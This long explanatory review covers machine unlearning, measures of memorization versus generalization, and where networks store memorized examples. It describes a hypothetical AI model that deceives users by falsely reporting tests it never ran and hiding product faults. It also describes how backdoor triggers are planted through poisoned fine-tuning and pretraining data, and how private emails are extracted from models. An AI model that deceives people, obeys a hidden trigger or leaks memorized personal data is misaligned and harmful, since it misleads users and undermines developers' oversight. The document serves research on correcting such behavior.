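# Matching correction methods to memorized and generalized unwanted behavior in AI models

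## Unwanted behaviors and the tools for correcting them

AI models learn from examples, and some of what they learn is unwanted. A language model may repeat private text from its training data, or help with a task that its developer wanted it to refuse. Developers can correct these behaviors with methods that range from changing a few numbers inside the model to training a new model from scratch. The methods differ greatly in cost, and a method that corrects one behavior may fail on another.

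The failures may stem from how the model acquired the behavior. A memorized behavior comes from one or a few training examples, and it disappears if the developer leaves those examples out of training. A generalized behavior comes from a pattern that many examples share, so it survives the loss of any single example and appears on inputs that were not in the training data. If this difference matters as much as some researchers think, it should guide the choice of correction.

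### How training produces behavior

A neural network has many simple processing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron combines signals from the layer before it and sends the result onward. Every connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine what the network does with an input. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, using a quantity called the gradient to find the direction of the shift. People don't program the patterns that emerge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image model might detect edges, while deeper layers combine such features into faces.

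Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, takes weeks or months, and gives the model its broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples to adapt it to a particular use.

A developer can find and delete a document in the training data fairly easily, but once training has turned that document into small changes across the model's weights, its effects are hard to locate. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast a trained model with a database because the model has no list of documents from which an engineer could delete one.

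### Four unwanted behaviors

Suppose someone posts a private letter online and a developer's web scrape picks it up. After training, a user types the opening line and the model recites the rest. Real models leak shorter items in this way. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that the open model GPT-J-6B, given only an empty email header, produced hundreds of real addresses from the Enron company's emails, which were in its training data. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) also found word-for-word recall of phone numbers and IP addresses in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*.

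A second model follows a hidden rule when a particular phrase appears in the prompt. In the worked example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), fine-tuning teaches a small language model to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests Quito. An attacker then puts the words "Quartz ledger:" before some training questions and changes the answers to agree with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. The resulting model answers "Lima" to the ordinary question and "Quito" when the phrase comes first. Security researchers call the hidden rule a backdoor and the phrase its trigger. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the backdoor, so a tester would have to guess the phrase. Backdoors can also enter during pretraining. *Gaperon* (2025) describes language models whose developers deliberately scattered 25,600 altered samples per trigger through the training text,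 so that a harmless sequence of words would switch the output from English to French or German.

A model trained on enough virology has the knowledge to answer questions that would help someone make a weapon, even if no single training document contains the whole answer. Much of this knowledge is also useful in medicine. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vaccine manufacture, which overlaps with the development of biological weapons. Such overlap is a source of entanglement, in which a model uses the same internal components, or similar internal representations, for content to be removed and content to be kept.

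The last case is a model that deceives its users across many tasks. It tells a programmer that it ran tests it never ran, and it tells a shopper that a product has no known faults after reading a list of them. This behavior is a disposition, a tendency to act a certain way across many situations, rather than a text or a fact. Developers may not be able to identify a set of documents that caused it. They also wouldn't want to erase the concept of deception, because a model without it would struggle to warn anyone about fraud.

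How often a behavior appears does not reliably indicate its origin. The backdoor is inactive in almost all conversations, yet it is a general rule, since the trigger phrase also works on questions that the attacker never altered.

### Unlearning, removal and suppression

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used. The forget set is the training data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the strict version. Let D be the full training data and F the forget set, so that D∖F is the retain set. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact when the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on D∖F. Large models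 rarely allow this, and researchers settle for closeness. One common standard requires, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are zero, the distributions coincide. Larger values permit a larger gap.

Under this definition, an unlearned model may still give correct answers on the forget set. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shape classifier whose forget set holds two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognizes the circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star, which had few others like it. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore separate two goals. "Untraining" reverses only the effect of the examples in the forget set.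 "Unlearning", in their narrower sense, removes the whole behavior that those examples represent, and is judged against a model that never saw any instance of that behavior. They place privacy requests under untraining, and backdoors and dangerous knowledge under unlearning.

The difference matters when the forget set is incomplete. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, use the term discovery rate for the share of the corrupted training data that the developer has found when correction begins. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that at a rate below 100 percent, the retain set still contains the rest of the bad data. A developer who knows the private letter can search for its copies, but one who finds twenty backdoored examples can't be sure there are no others. For biology, even the target is disputable. Yoon and colleagues raise a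 similar question about bomb-making, asking whether a ban on help should cover only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude from their definition abilities so general that no natural subset of the data accounts for them, such as detecting edges in images. A habit of deceiving may also be too general to trace to such a subset.

Correcting an unwanted behavior can mean removing what produces it or only suppressing it, so that the model no longer shows the behavior but still could. For example, a model trained to decline questions about viruses may know as much virology as before. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* that most methods make a pretrained model appear to have only general knowledge while leaving hazardous knowledge mixed in with it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes how this can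 happen inside a network when some neurons learn to suppress the target knowledge without erasing it.

Deleting information from the training data does not guarantee that a model will stop producing it either. Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without a certain phone number might still generate that number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general.

Whether suppression is enough depends on who has access to the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks it as the weakest of three levels of forgetting, one that holds against outsiders who can only send ordinary prompts. Anyone who can download the weights can also train them further. A relearning test imitates this by training the model briefly and checking whether the supposedly removed content returns faster than it would in a model that never had it. Roland and colleagues, for example, fine-tune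 on 512 passages from the forbidden subject. The comparison model is essential because any capable model will learn some virology from virology texts.

### Four families of tools

Localized editing changes or deletes a small, chosen set of weights, neurons or directions (particular combinations of neuron activity or weights) in a trained model. Engineers first search for the components that causally influence the behavior, a step that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as standard. For facts, they often find these components in the feed-forward blocks, parts of each layer that can work like a lookup table. They can then alter a block so that, for example, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Schoepf and colleagues describe a method called Potion for countering the effects of corrupted data. It weakens the weights that matter disproportionately to the forget set (the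 examples to be unlearned) and selects more weights until accuracy on that set falls below a threshold. Potion rests on the assumption that the unwanted content is stored in a few places.

Isolation training avoids the search because the developer decides in advance where the content will go. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the developer reserves a small part of the network for, say, biology. Examples labeled as biology can change only the reserved weights. The program switches the reserved part off for examples labeled as safe, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabeled examples can change all the weights. At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Other versions give each training example its own small share of neurons, which requires no labels but can isolate only what is specific to single examples. Jin and colleagues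 adapt the idea to models that have finished pretraining by adding new removable blocks and moving the hazardous knowledge into them through further training.

With fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples and the training process determines which weights change. The examples can show a better answer or a refusal. The developer can also train on the forget set with the training goal reversed, so that each step makes the unwanted text less likely. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, warn that this reversal, known as gradient ascent, is unstable in large models and often damages unrelated abilities. Another option is to continue training on only the retain set and hope that the rest fades.

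Retraining means discarding the model and training a new one on data without the unwanted part. Researchers often call it the gold standard, but its success depends on how accurately the unwanted data has been identified. A shortcut called SISA trains separate sub-models on separate portions of the data, so a deletion request requires retraining only some of them. Lizzo and Heck judge SISA rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a special training setup and far more storage.

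| Tool | What the developer must know | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Localized editing | Where the model stores the behavior | Low once the search is done; no full training run |
| Isolation training | Usually, which content to isolate, at least for part of the data | About one training run; general learning was 6% slower in a small model tested by Shilov and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | Examples of the behavior or of its replacement | Far below pretraining; reportedly about $10,000 for DeepSeek-V3, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
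| Retraining | Ideally, every training example behind the behavior | A full new run; developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same report's estimate |

### The argument for choosing by regularity

The case for matching the tool to the behavior rests on three premises:

1. Unwanted behaviors differ in regularity, the degree to which the examples behind a behavior share a pattern.
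2. Regularity affects how a model stores a behavior and how the behavior returns after correction.
3. Storage and return decide which tools work.

If all three hold, a developer should choose the tool by regularity. The argument draws mainly on Schoepf and colleagues, who sort correction tasks by regularity and discovery rate. Random wrong labels are at the low end of their regularity scale, and a trigger that always leads to the same wrong answer is at the high end.

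Researchers get evidence for the first premise by training many models with and without particular examples and comparing the predictions. The memorization score and the consistency score (C-score) both use this method, which is feasible for small networks but takes a great deal of compute for large ones.

The second premise makes two claims, which need different experiments. The first, about storage, rests on the reasoning that random errors have nothing in common that would lead a model to store them in the same weights, whereas a trigger may depend on a few specific neurons. Researchers can test this by planting errors of known regularity, deleting neurons and checking which errors vanish. Schoepf and colleagues offer part of their account of storage as a hypothesis to explain why certain methods fail, so those failures are not independent evidence for it. To test the second claim, about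 whether unwanted behavior returns, researchers can train again on data that still contains some undiscovered errors. A few leftover trigger examples could teach the whole rule again, while a leftover wrong label should do little harm beyond its own example. Relearning tests are the nearest equivalent in language models.

The relevant evidence for the third premise is a direct comparison of several tools on the same network, with errors that vary in how regular they are. To do well, a tool must make the network answer the corrupted examples correctly without reducing its accuracy on the clean ones.

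Even if the premises are true, the conclusion could be wrong, because discovery rate and entanglement also affect the outcome and either could outweigh regularity in a given case. A single tool that worked across the whole range would make the choice unnecessary. Schoepf and colleagues designed REM to be such a tool, but their experiments use small image classifiers. A random wrong label is reasonably similar to the recited letter, and a visual trigger to the hidden phrase, but neither resembles broad knowledge of virology or a habit of deceiving.

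## Measuring whether a behavior is memorized or generalized

For image classifiers, two scores measure how much a prediction depends on a single training example and how well a model can learn to make that prediction from the rest of the data. Both require training hundreds or thousands of models, so researchers studying large language models rely on tests that provide some of the same information using a single trained model or much smaller models.

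### The memorization score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorization score of a single training example as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S∖i].

S is the training set, xᵢ is its i-th input and yᵢ is that input's recorded label. S∖i is the same set without that example. A is the training procedure and h is the model it produces. Training involves chance, so each term is the share of models that would give xᵢ its recorded label if training ran many times. For example, if 98 of 100 models trained with a picture labeled "bee" call it a bee, and 30 of 100 models trained without it do, the score is 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5.

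The score uses the recorded label, even if it is wrong. If someone labeled the bee picture "truck", then "truck" counts as the correct prediction, and hardly any model will predict "truck" without having trained on that picture. Pictures with random wrong labels therefore score close to 1.

Rare examples with correct labels can score just as high. Feldman's explanation is that natural data has a long tail of unusual cases, many of which appear only once in a training set. From one example, a training procedure can't tell whether a case belongs to a small group that will appear again or is an outlier or a mistake, so it has to fit all of them to predict well. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labeled photographs. About 32 percent of the training images had estimated scores of 0.3 or more. Leaving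 those images out reduced accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for an equal number of randomly chosen images. Deleting every high-scoring example would therefore remove useful information along with the errors.

Computing the score separately for each example would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70 percent of the data, with 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of two smaller collections. They could then compare models trained with a given image to models trained without it, and use every run to score every image. They also tried a shortcut on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, in which they kept the earlier layers of one fully trained network and retrained only the last layer. This found 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099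 from full retraining, so most of the memorization had evidently happened before the last layer.

### The consistency profile and the C-score

*Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces its measure with English verbs. Most verbs form the past tense with "-ed", so someone who has never seen "kissed" can work it out from "kicked" and "brewed". No other verb helps a learner predict that "go" becomes "went", and children who have picked up the "-ed" rule often say "goed" for a while. "Sang" falls between these cases, because a few other verbs, such as "ring", follow the same pattern. Verbs that look alike can also interfere with each other. For example, "need" becomes "needed", but "seek" becomes "sought".

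The consistency profile tracks how well models predict an example they did not train on as the training set grows:

C(n; x, y) = E_D[Pr(f(x; D∖{(x, y)}) = y)].

Here x is the input, y is its label, D is a random training set of n examples, and f(x; D∖{(x, y)}) is the prediction for x by a model trained on D without the example (x, y). E_D is the average over many such sets. For "kissed", the profile would rise early, since even a small sample of verbs contains many that end in "-ed". The profile for "went" would stay low no matter how many other verbs the model learned. The profile for "sang" would rise late, once the sample was big enough to include "rang" and similar verbs.

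The consistency score, or C-score, condenses the profile into one number by averaging over training-set sizes:

C(x, y) = E_n[C(n; x, y)].

The higher an example's C-score, the better a model can learn its answer from other examples. The score has no natural cutoff between high and low. Jiang and colleagues found that most ImageNet classes have a large group of very regular pictures and a tail of rare, ambiguous ones.

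They estimated the scores with a sampling scheme like Feldman and Zhang's. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, they drew random subsets containing 10, 20 and so on up to 90 percent of the data and trained 2,000 models for each size, or 18,000 in all. A naive calculation would have required more than two trillion models. They tested each model on every image outside its subset. A later check suggested that 64 models per size would have given nearly the same ranking. For ImageNet, where a single run takes far more compute, they used only the 70 percent size.

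Typical, well-centered pictures ranked highest. Mislabeled pictures, ambiguous ones and unusual ones, such as a burning forest or a fallen bottle, ranked lowest. On some of these, models trained on 90 percent of the data did worse than chance because the regular examples led them to predict another class. Jiang and colleagues compare this with saying "goed" instead of "went", which applies the regular past tense to an irregular verb.

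The memorization score and the C-score are closely related. The second term of the memorization score is one point on the consistency profile, and the first term is close to 1 because a network usually fits nearly all its training examples. As Feldman and Zhang note, the memorization score is then roughly one minus the held-out accuracy. This approximation fails for examples that a model can't learn even when they are in the training set, because both their C-score and their memorization score are low.

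### Learning speed as a cheap substitute

Even a few hundred training runs are too many for most purposes, so Jiang and colleagues looked for quantities that would rank examples in a similar order to the C-score with less computation. One candidate was distance, since an image surrounded by similar images with the same label should be regular. When distance was measured on raw pixels, even the best version had a rank correlation of only about 0.15 with the C-score, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Pixels mainly capture features like a strong silhouette, and two pictures of bears can differ in almost every pixel. Distances between a trained network's internal representations did better, but the ranking still depended heavily on how the researchers defined distance.

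Learning speed did much better. It can be measured in a single training run by averaging the network's confidence in each example's label as training proceeds, and this running average reached a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the C-score. This is probably because examples with a common pattern push the weights in the same direction, so the network learns them earlier than exceptions. Jiang and colleagues used learning speed to find mislabeled images by giving random labels to a quarter of CIFAR-10 and flagging the images that the network learned most slowly. More than 95 percent of the flagged images were ones they had relabeled.

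The same shortcut works for memorization scores. Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, found that these scores had a correlation of −0.80 with average confidence on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100. The correlations are negative because quickly learned examples are less memorized. Computing average confidence on CIFAR-10 took 73 seconds, about 0.02 percent of the time the full scores required. If nobody kept records during training, a developer can fine-tune the finished model on fresh data and see which predictions change most, but the correlation is weaker, at 0.62 to 0.67. Loss curvature did about as well but took longer to compute than retraining the model. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, repeated the comparison on vision transformers, which process images with an architecture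 similar to that of language models. The correlations for confidence were between −0.79 and −0.90, so the shortcut doesn't depend on the older type of image network.

Slow learning is a good sign of a random labeling error, but it would not reliably reveal a backdoor. Backdoor images all share the same trigger and false label, so each one reinforces the same association, and a network should learn them quickly.

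### One image and a thousand images

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the effect of one image can differ from the effect of a group. In a training set of 50,000 images, 1,000 have random wrong labels. Another 1,000 have a small yellow square in the corner and are labeled "truck" regardless of what they show. The developer trains many models and averages the results for each kind of error.

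| Illustrative figures | Random wrong labels | Yellow square, always "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the recorded false label after training on everything | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| The same chance with that one image left out | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Memorization score of one image | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Chance of the false label with all 1,000 left out | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Effect of removing the whole group | 0.97 | 0.98 |

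If a picture of a frog mislabeled "ship" is left out of the training set, the model classifies it as a frog because it looks like any other frog. But the model still classifies a left-out frog with a yellow square as a truck, because 999 other training images teach the same rule. Leaving out all 1,000 images ends the behavior in both cases.

For the random errors, the individual scores add up to the effect of removing the whole group. A thousand scores of 0.97 sum to 970, which is also the number of predictions expected to change when the group is removed. For the trigger images, the individual scores sum to 10, although removing the group changes about 980 predictions. Feldman and Zhang's sampling method misses this group effect because it trains each model on a random 70 percent of the data, so a model that lacks one trigger image still has about 700 others. To measure the effect, a developer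 has to remove the whole group, and so must already know or guess which examples belong together.

A memorization score therefore measures whether one example taught the behavior by itself, while removing a group of examples tests whether they taught it together. A score near zero doesn't show that an example was harmless, because it may have taught the behavior in combination with others.

A related complication is that the C-score depends on the data from which the training subsets are drawn. The trigger images have a high C-score within the corrupted set, because even a 10 percent subset contains about 100 of them. The same images with the same labels score near zero against clean data, because nothing there suggests that a frog with a yellow square is a truck. Jiang and colleagues found a milder form of this dependence when they cut every C-score group in CIFAR-10 to about 400 images.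 The network learned the regular images more slowly, because most of the images that resembled them were gone, and learned the irregular ones faster, because fewer images competed with them. They write that "a regular example in isolation is no different to an outlier". The regularity of an unwanted behavior therefore has to be measured within the data that taught it, including the bad part. This measurement doesn't show where a network stores the behavior, which researchers investigate by other means, such as counting the neurons that a prediction depends on.

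### Recitation from a prefix

The most common test for language models needs no retraining. A tester gives the model the first part of a passage from its training text (the prefix) and checks whether it continues with the second part (the suffix) word for word. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers usually choose 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each part.

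In the simplest version the model picks the likeliest token at every step, and the passage either matches or doesn't. Newer versions compute the probability of the whole suffix s after the prefix p by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

P(s | p) = P(t₁ | p) · P(t₂ | p, t₁) · … · P(t_k | p, t₁, …, t_{k−1}).

A suffix with a probability of 0.01 would appear about once in 100 attempts, so the simple test could miss it. Longer prefixes extract more text, but *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that no prefix is long enough to extract an arbitrary suffix, so the test does depend on what the model has stored. The 2026 paper on near-verbatim extraction also counts continuations that differ from the original in a few places, and *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) examines whether the result changes with the text around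 the prefix.

Many researchers call this kind of recitation memorization, which *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes as a prominent definition. But recitation can have other causes. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and found 151,598 training passages that it could complete word for word. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and retrained from scratch. Across the model sizes they tried, the retrained models still completed up to 40 percent of the deleted passages.

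Liu and colleagues found near-copies that the exact search had missed for each surviving passage they looked up. They then filtered much more strictly, deleting any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target passage. About 1 percent of the passages survived, and these tended to be simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, that a model can continue without having stored them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran the same experiment with OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion weights, and found that much of what the model reproduced was software licenses and other boilerplate.

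Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They took texts too recent to be in a model's training data and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. Even when random tokens had replaced about half of each copy, a small model learned to reproduce the original perfectly. No single example contained the full passage, so searching for a source document would have found nothing.

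Recitation shows that a text can leak, which is often what a privacy officer needs to know, but it can't show whether deleting a particular document would prevent the leak.

### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried Feldman's score over to text. They replaced the chance of a correct label with the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly, and averaged it over models trained with and without the document:

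mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) with x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) with x not in S].

M is that share of correct tokens, and S is now a random subset of the training documents. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three text collections. Each model had about 112 million weights and was trained on a quarter of the documents in its collection.

In the news collection, strange-looking documents scored highest, at around 0.6. These included text in capitals, recipes, and pages in several languages. Reports of particular events came next, including one about a suspended student in Texas that scored 0.28. Articles about stock options that a website had generated from a template scored below 0.04, because a model could learn nearly the same words from hundreds of similar articles. Among documents with at least one near-duplicate, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation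 of −0.39. Prefix tests show the opposite trend, because models reproduce repeated text more readily.

Among tests for language models, this one comes closest to measuring memorization as a behavior that depends on one example, so it also misses behavior that depends on a group of examples. The models were tiny by current standards, and they went through their data 60 times, which encourages memorization far more than ordinary pretraining does. The scores show that the continuum exists in text as well as in images, but they can't be used to estimate how much a commercial model has memorized any particular document.

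Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, offer a substitute that works on one finished model. A suffix may be likely because it belongs to its prefix or because it is likely almost anywhere. After "The murder was committed by", a model might produce "John Doe" without having stored any such sentence. Their test calls a passage memorized only if it meets two conditions:

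P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n.

The first condition is the ordinary recitation test with a threshold m. In the second, P(s) is the average probability of the suffix after prefixes drawn at random from the training data (5,000 in the main experiments). The threshold n comes from passages known to be easy to guess. In one low-scoring passage, "special prosecutor" led to "Leon Jaworski", a well-known name from the Watergate affair, which was only about three times more likely there than after random prefixes. The name of an obscure "Autonomie Club" was over 3,000 times more likely after its own prefix.

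In the largest Llama and OPT models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, which have 13 billion weights, 55 to 90 percent of the passages that counted as memorized under the first condition failed the second. The share was highest for short names. It was still about 40 percent for 50-token suffixes whose full sequences each occurred only once in the training data, so a text can be unique in the data and still be easy to predict. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that unlearning aimed at particular passages will mostly fail for common, easily predicted text like this. Their conclusion fits the argument for choosing a correction by regularity, but they did not test any removal method.

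The test that uses less compute had a correlation of 0.71 with the retraining test on 50 Wikipedia passages, each with its own retrained comparison model of 124 million weights. That is good enough to rank passages for closer inspection. The thresholds need resetting for every model, and the test has so far worked only on models with no training beyond pretraining. A chat assistant's further training changes which prefixes are typical, so the random sample would no longer be representative.

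### Unfamiliar prompts

Another family of tests changes the question and leaves the model unchanged. If an answer depends on the wording of a training text, the model may no longer give it when the question is paraphrased, whereas a learned pattern should carry over to unseen inputs. For example, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as known only if the model picks the right answer in three phrasings, such as "X was born in Y", "X's place of birth is Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y".

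Memorization and generalization are easier to separate in chess. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compares play in positions that players have analyzed for generations with play in novel ones. Recall can help in the first kind of position but won't be enough in the second, and a chess program can grade every move. Testers can also look for knowledge that a model could hardly have worked out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a test that hides one of the answer options in a published exam question and asks the model to restore it. Leading commercial models succeed far more often than chance would allow, which suggests that the questions were in their training data.

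These tests take little compute and work on models whose training data is secret. They are also the natural choice for backdoors and dispositions, where the concern is how the model will act on new inputs. But they measure how far a behavior extends, not how many examples taught it. A model might learn a phone number from one web page and give it correctly in answer to five differently worded questions. The behavior would pass a paraphrase test, even though the model would not have learned it without that page. Failure on a paraphrase doesn't prove recall either, because weak models are often sensitive to wording. It is also hard to be sure that a prompt is unfamiliar to a model trained on web-scale data, as the near-copies in Liu and colleagues' experiment show.

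### Influence functions

Researchers can also measure how much a training document affects outputs other than the prediction of its own text. Zhang and colleagues measured this directly with their 400 models. For a typical news article outside the training set, no single training document made a noticeable difference to the prediction. Predictions for a few articles depended strongly on one document, usually an almost identical report on another website. When many templated pages resembled the article, the influence was split among them. Influence concentrated in one or two sources therefore suggests memorization, while influence spread thinly over many sources suggests a shared pattern.

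Influence functions estimate the same quantity from a single trained model. In the notation of Sindlinger and colleagues, the influence of a training example z on an output z′ is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(θ*, z).

L is the model's error on an example, θ* is the final weights, and ∇L is the gradient of that error with respect to the weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix describing how the average training error curves around the final weights. Multiplying the gradient for z by the inverse of H estimates how the weights would move if z counted slightly less in training. The first factor converts that movement into a change in error on z′. A large positive value means the model would do worse on z′ without z.

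The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the error, which is rarely true of neural networks, and H can only be roughly approximated for large models. The formula also measures the effect of one example at a time, so even an exact calculation would show that each yellow-square image has little influence.

Earlier studies of large language models had mostly assumed that the top-ranked examples were the relevant ones. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then training them again without any sentence that filters had linked to a given grammatical pattern or fact. One pattern was the use of words like "anymore", which sounds right in "I'm not playing anymore" and wrong without the "not". The largest model preferred the correct version 86 percent of the time when the relevant sentences were in the data, but only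 54 percent, close to chance, when they were removed. Removing any one of those sentences would presumably have changed nothing, so the language model shows the same kind of group effect as the trigger images.

They then looked at the ten training sentences that influence functions ranked highest for each test item. The best-recovered pattern was sentences such as "There are few cars", for which up to 86 percent of the top ten contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30 percent, while a plain keyword search got every one right. Many of the apparent misses were still loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model with "The boy hurt himself".

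Facts were harder: at most 35 percent of the top ten sentences named both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and many named only one. The retraining results suggest why. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its data reasonably supported. Retraining without any of the sentences that the filters had matched to those facts removed 261 of them and left about 400. The rest may have come from related facts, general tendencies or sentences that the filters missed. Even a fact as specific as someone's birthplace can therefore have sources that a list of relevant sentences would miss.

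All these results come from small models, with one training run per setting. Even at this scale, checks take a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, reports about 5,700 hours of GPU time for retraining alone. For now, influence functions are best for suggesting which documents to examine. A developer who needs to know whether those documents caused a behavior still has to remove them and retrain, at least on a small model.

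### A text that is everywhere and recited word for word

The tests differ most on a famous speech that thousands of web pages quote and a model can recite exactly. A prefix test would classify the speech as memorized. Counterfactual memorization would give each page a score near zero, because the model could learn the same words from the others. The test by Tiwari and colleagues should, like the prefix test, classify the speech as memorized. It rules out suffixes that are common in any context, but the second half of the speech is very unlikely after a random prefix, however many copies exist.

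The disagreement arises because the speech meets only half of the definition of generalized behavior. The model could still recite it if any one source were removed from the training data, but knowing it by heart doesn't help the model with any other speech. The table compares the speech with three other cases and gives the expected results for each, based on the experiments above.

| Behavior | Survives the loss of one source? | Survives the loss of all copies and near-copies? | Extends to new content? |
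|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting a private letter posted once | No | No | No |
| Reciting a much-quoted speech | Yes | No | No |
| Counting in Roman numerals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obeying a backdoor trigger | Yes | No, if "copies" means all the altered examples | Yes |

A prefix test gives the same result for the first three rows, and a single-document score gives the same result for the last three. Working out which row a behavior belongs in therefore takes at least two tests, one that removes training data and one that tries new inputs.

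As with the letter, the developer can specify exactly which words of the speech to remove. But as with the backdoor, the behavior may remain if some of its sources stay in the data. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, famous quotations were among the passages the model still reproduced after exact copies were deleted. A forget set for the speech would have to cover excerpts, misquotations and reprints with different punctuation, most of which an exact search won't find.

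## Confining memorized examples to removable neurons

To delete what a model learned from one training example, a developer needs to know which weights to change. In small image classifiers, a memorized example seems to depend on a few neurons scattered through the network. Researchers have built on this finding with training methods that collect memorized content in neurons chosen in advance, first in image classifiers and later in language models.

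### Where memorized examples sit

Many researchers used to think that memorization happened in the last few layers of a network, because the answers for mislabeled images seemed to form only there. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 and two collections of digit images, MNIST and SVHN. They gave 10 percent of the training images random wrong labels, trained networks until they reproduced nearly all the labels, and then altered one layer at a time.

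The researchers first tested layer rewinding. They saved a copy of the network after every pass through the data, then returned a single layer of the finished network to an earlier copy. By the thirtieth pass the networks had learned fewer than 20 percent of the false labels, so rewinding a layer that stored those labels should have erased them. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on the false labels. The layers that did matter differed between architectures, and they were the same ones that mattered for correctly labeled images.

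The second test reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labeled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the false labels, even though they were not used in the retraining. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to produce them. Failure to recover the false labels doesn't show that the reset layer had stored them, because retraining may have settled on a different solution. For one MNIST layer, accuracy on the false labels passed 70 percent during retraining but finished below 10 percent.

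Maini and colleagues then tested individual neurons instead of layers. For each image, they searched for the neuron whose removal would most increase the error on that image while doing the least damage on a random batch of others. They set that neuron's output to zero and repeated the search until the network changed its answer. (In the layers that scan a picture for features, they removed a whole channel, the group of units that detects one feature across the whole picture.) The network's answer changed after an average of 5.1 removals for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about 10 percent higher after the removals for mislabeled images than after those for correctly labeled ones. The removed neurons came from many layers, in similar proportions for both kinds of image.

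A low count doesn't prove that a few neurons store the false label. Most of what the network has learned favors the true label, so the false one may win by a narrow margin that almost any well-chosen damage would erase. The count is still useful for finding mislabeled images. It scored 0.89 at detecting them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, about the same as learning speed, which scored 0.87. It also works on a finished model without training records.

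Stronger evidence of separate storage comes from a task whose solution is known exactly. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number such as 97. They replaced 35 percent of the training answers with random ones. The networks learned the false answers and solved new sums almost perfectly. The weights of neurons that implement the rule rise and fall in a regular wave, so the researchers could rank neurons by how wavelike their weights were. When they deleted the least wavelike neurons first, the network lost the false answers and still solved new sums. Deleting the most wavelike first had the opposite effect. When they penalized large weights during training, almost no memorizing neurons formed, and the network gave the true answers even to sums whose training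 answers were false.

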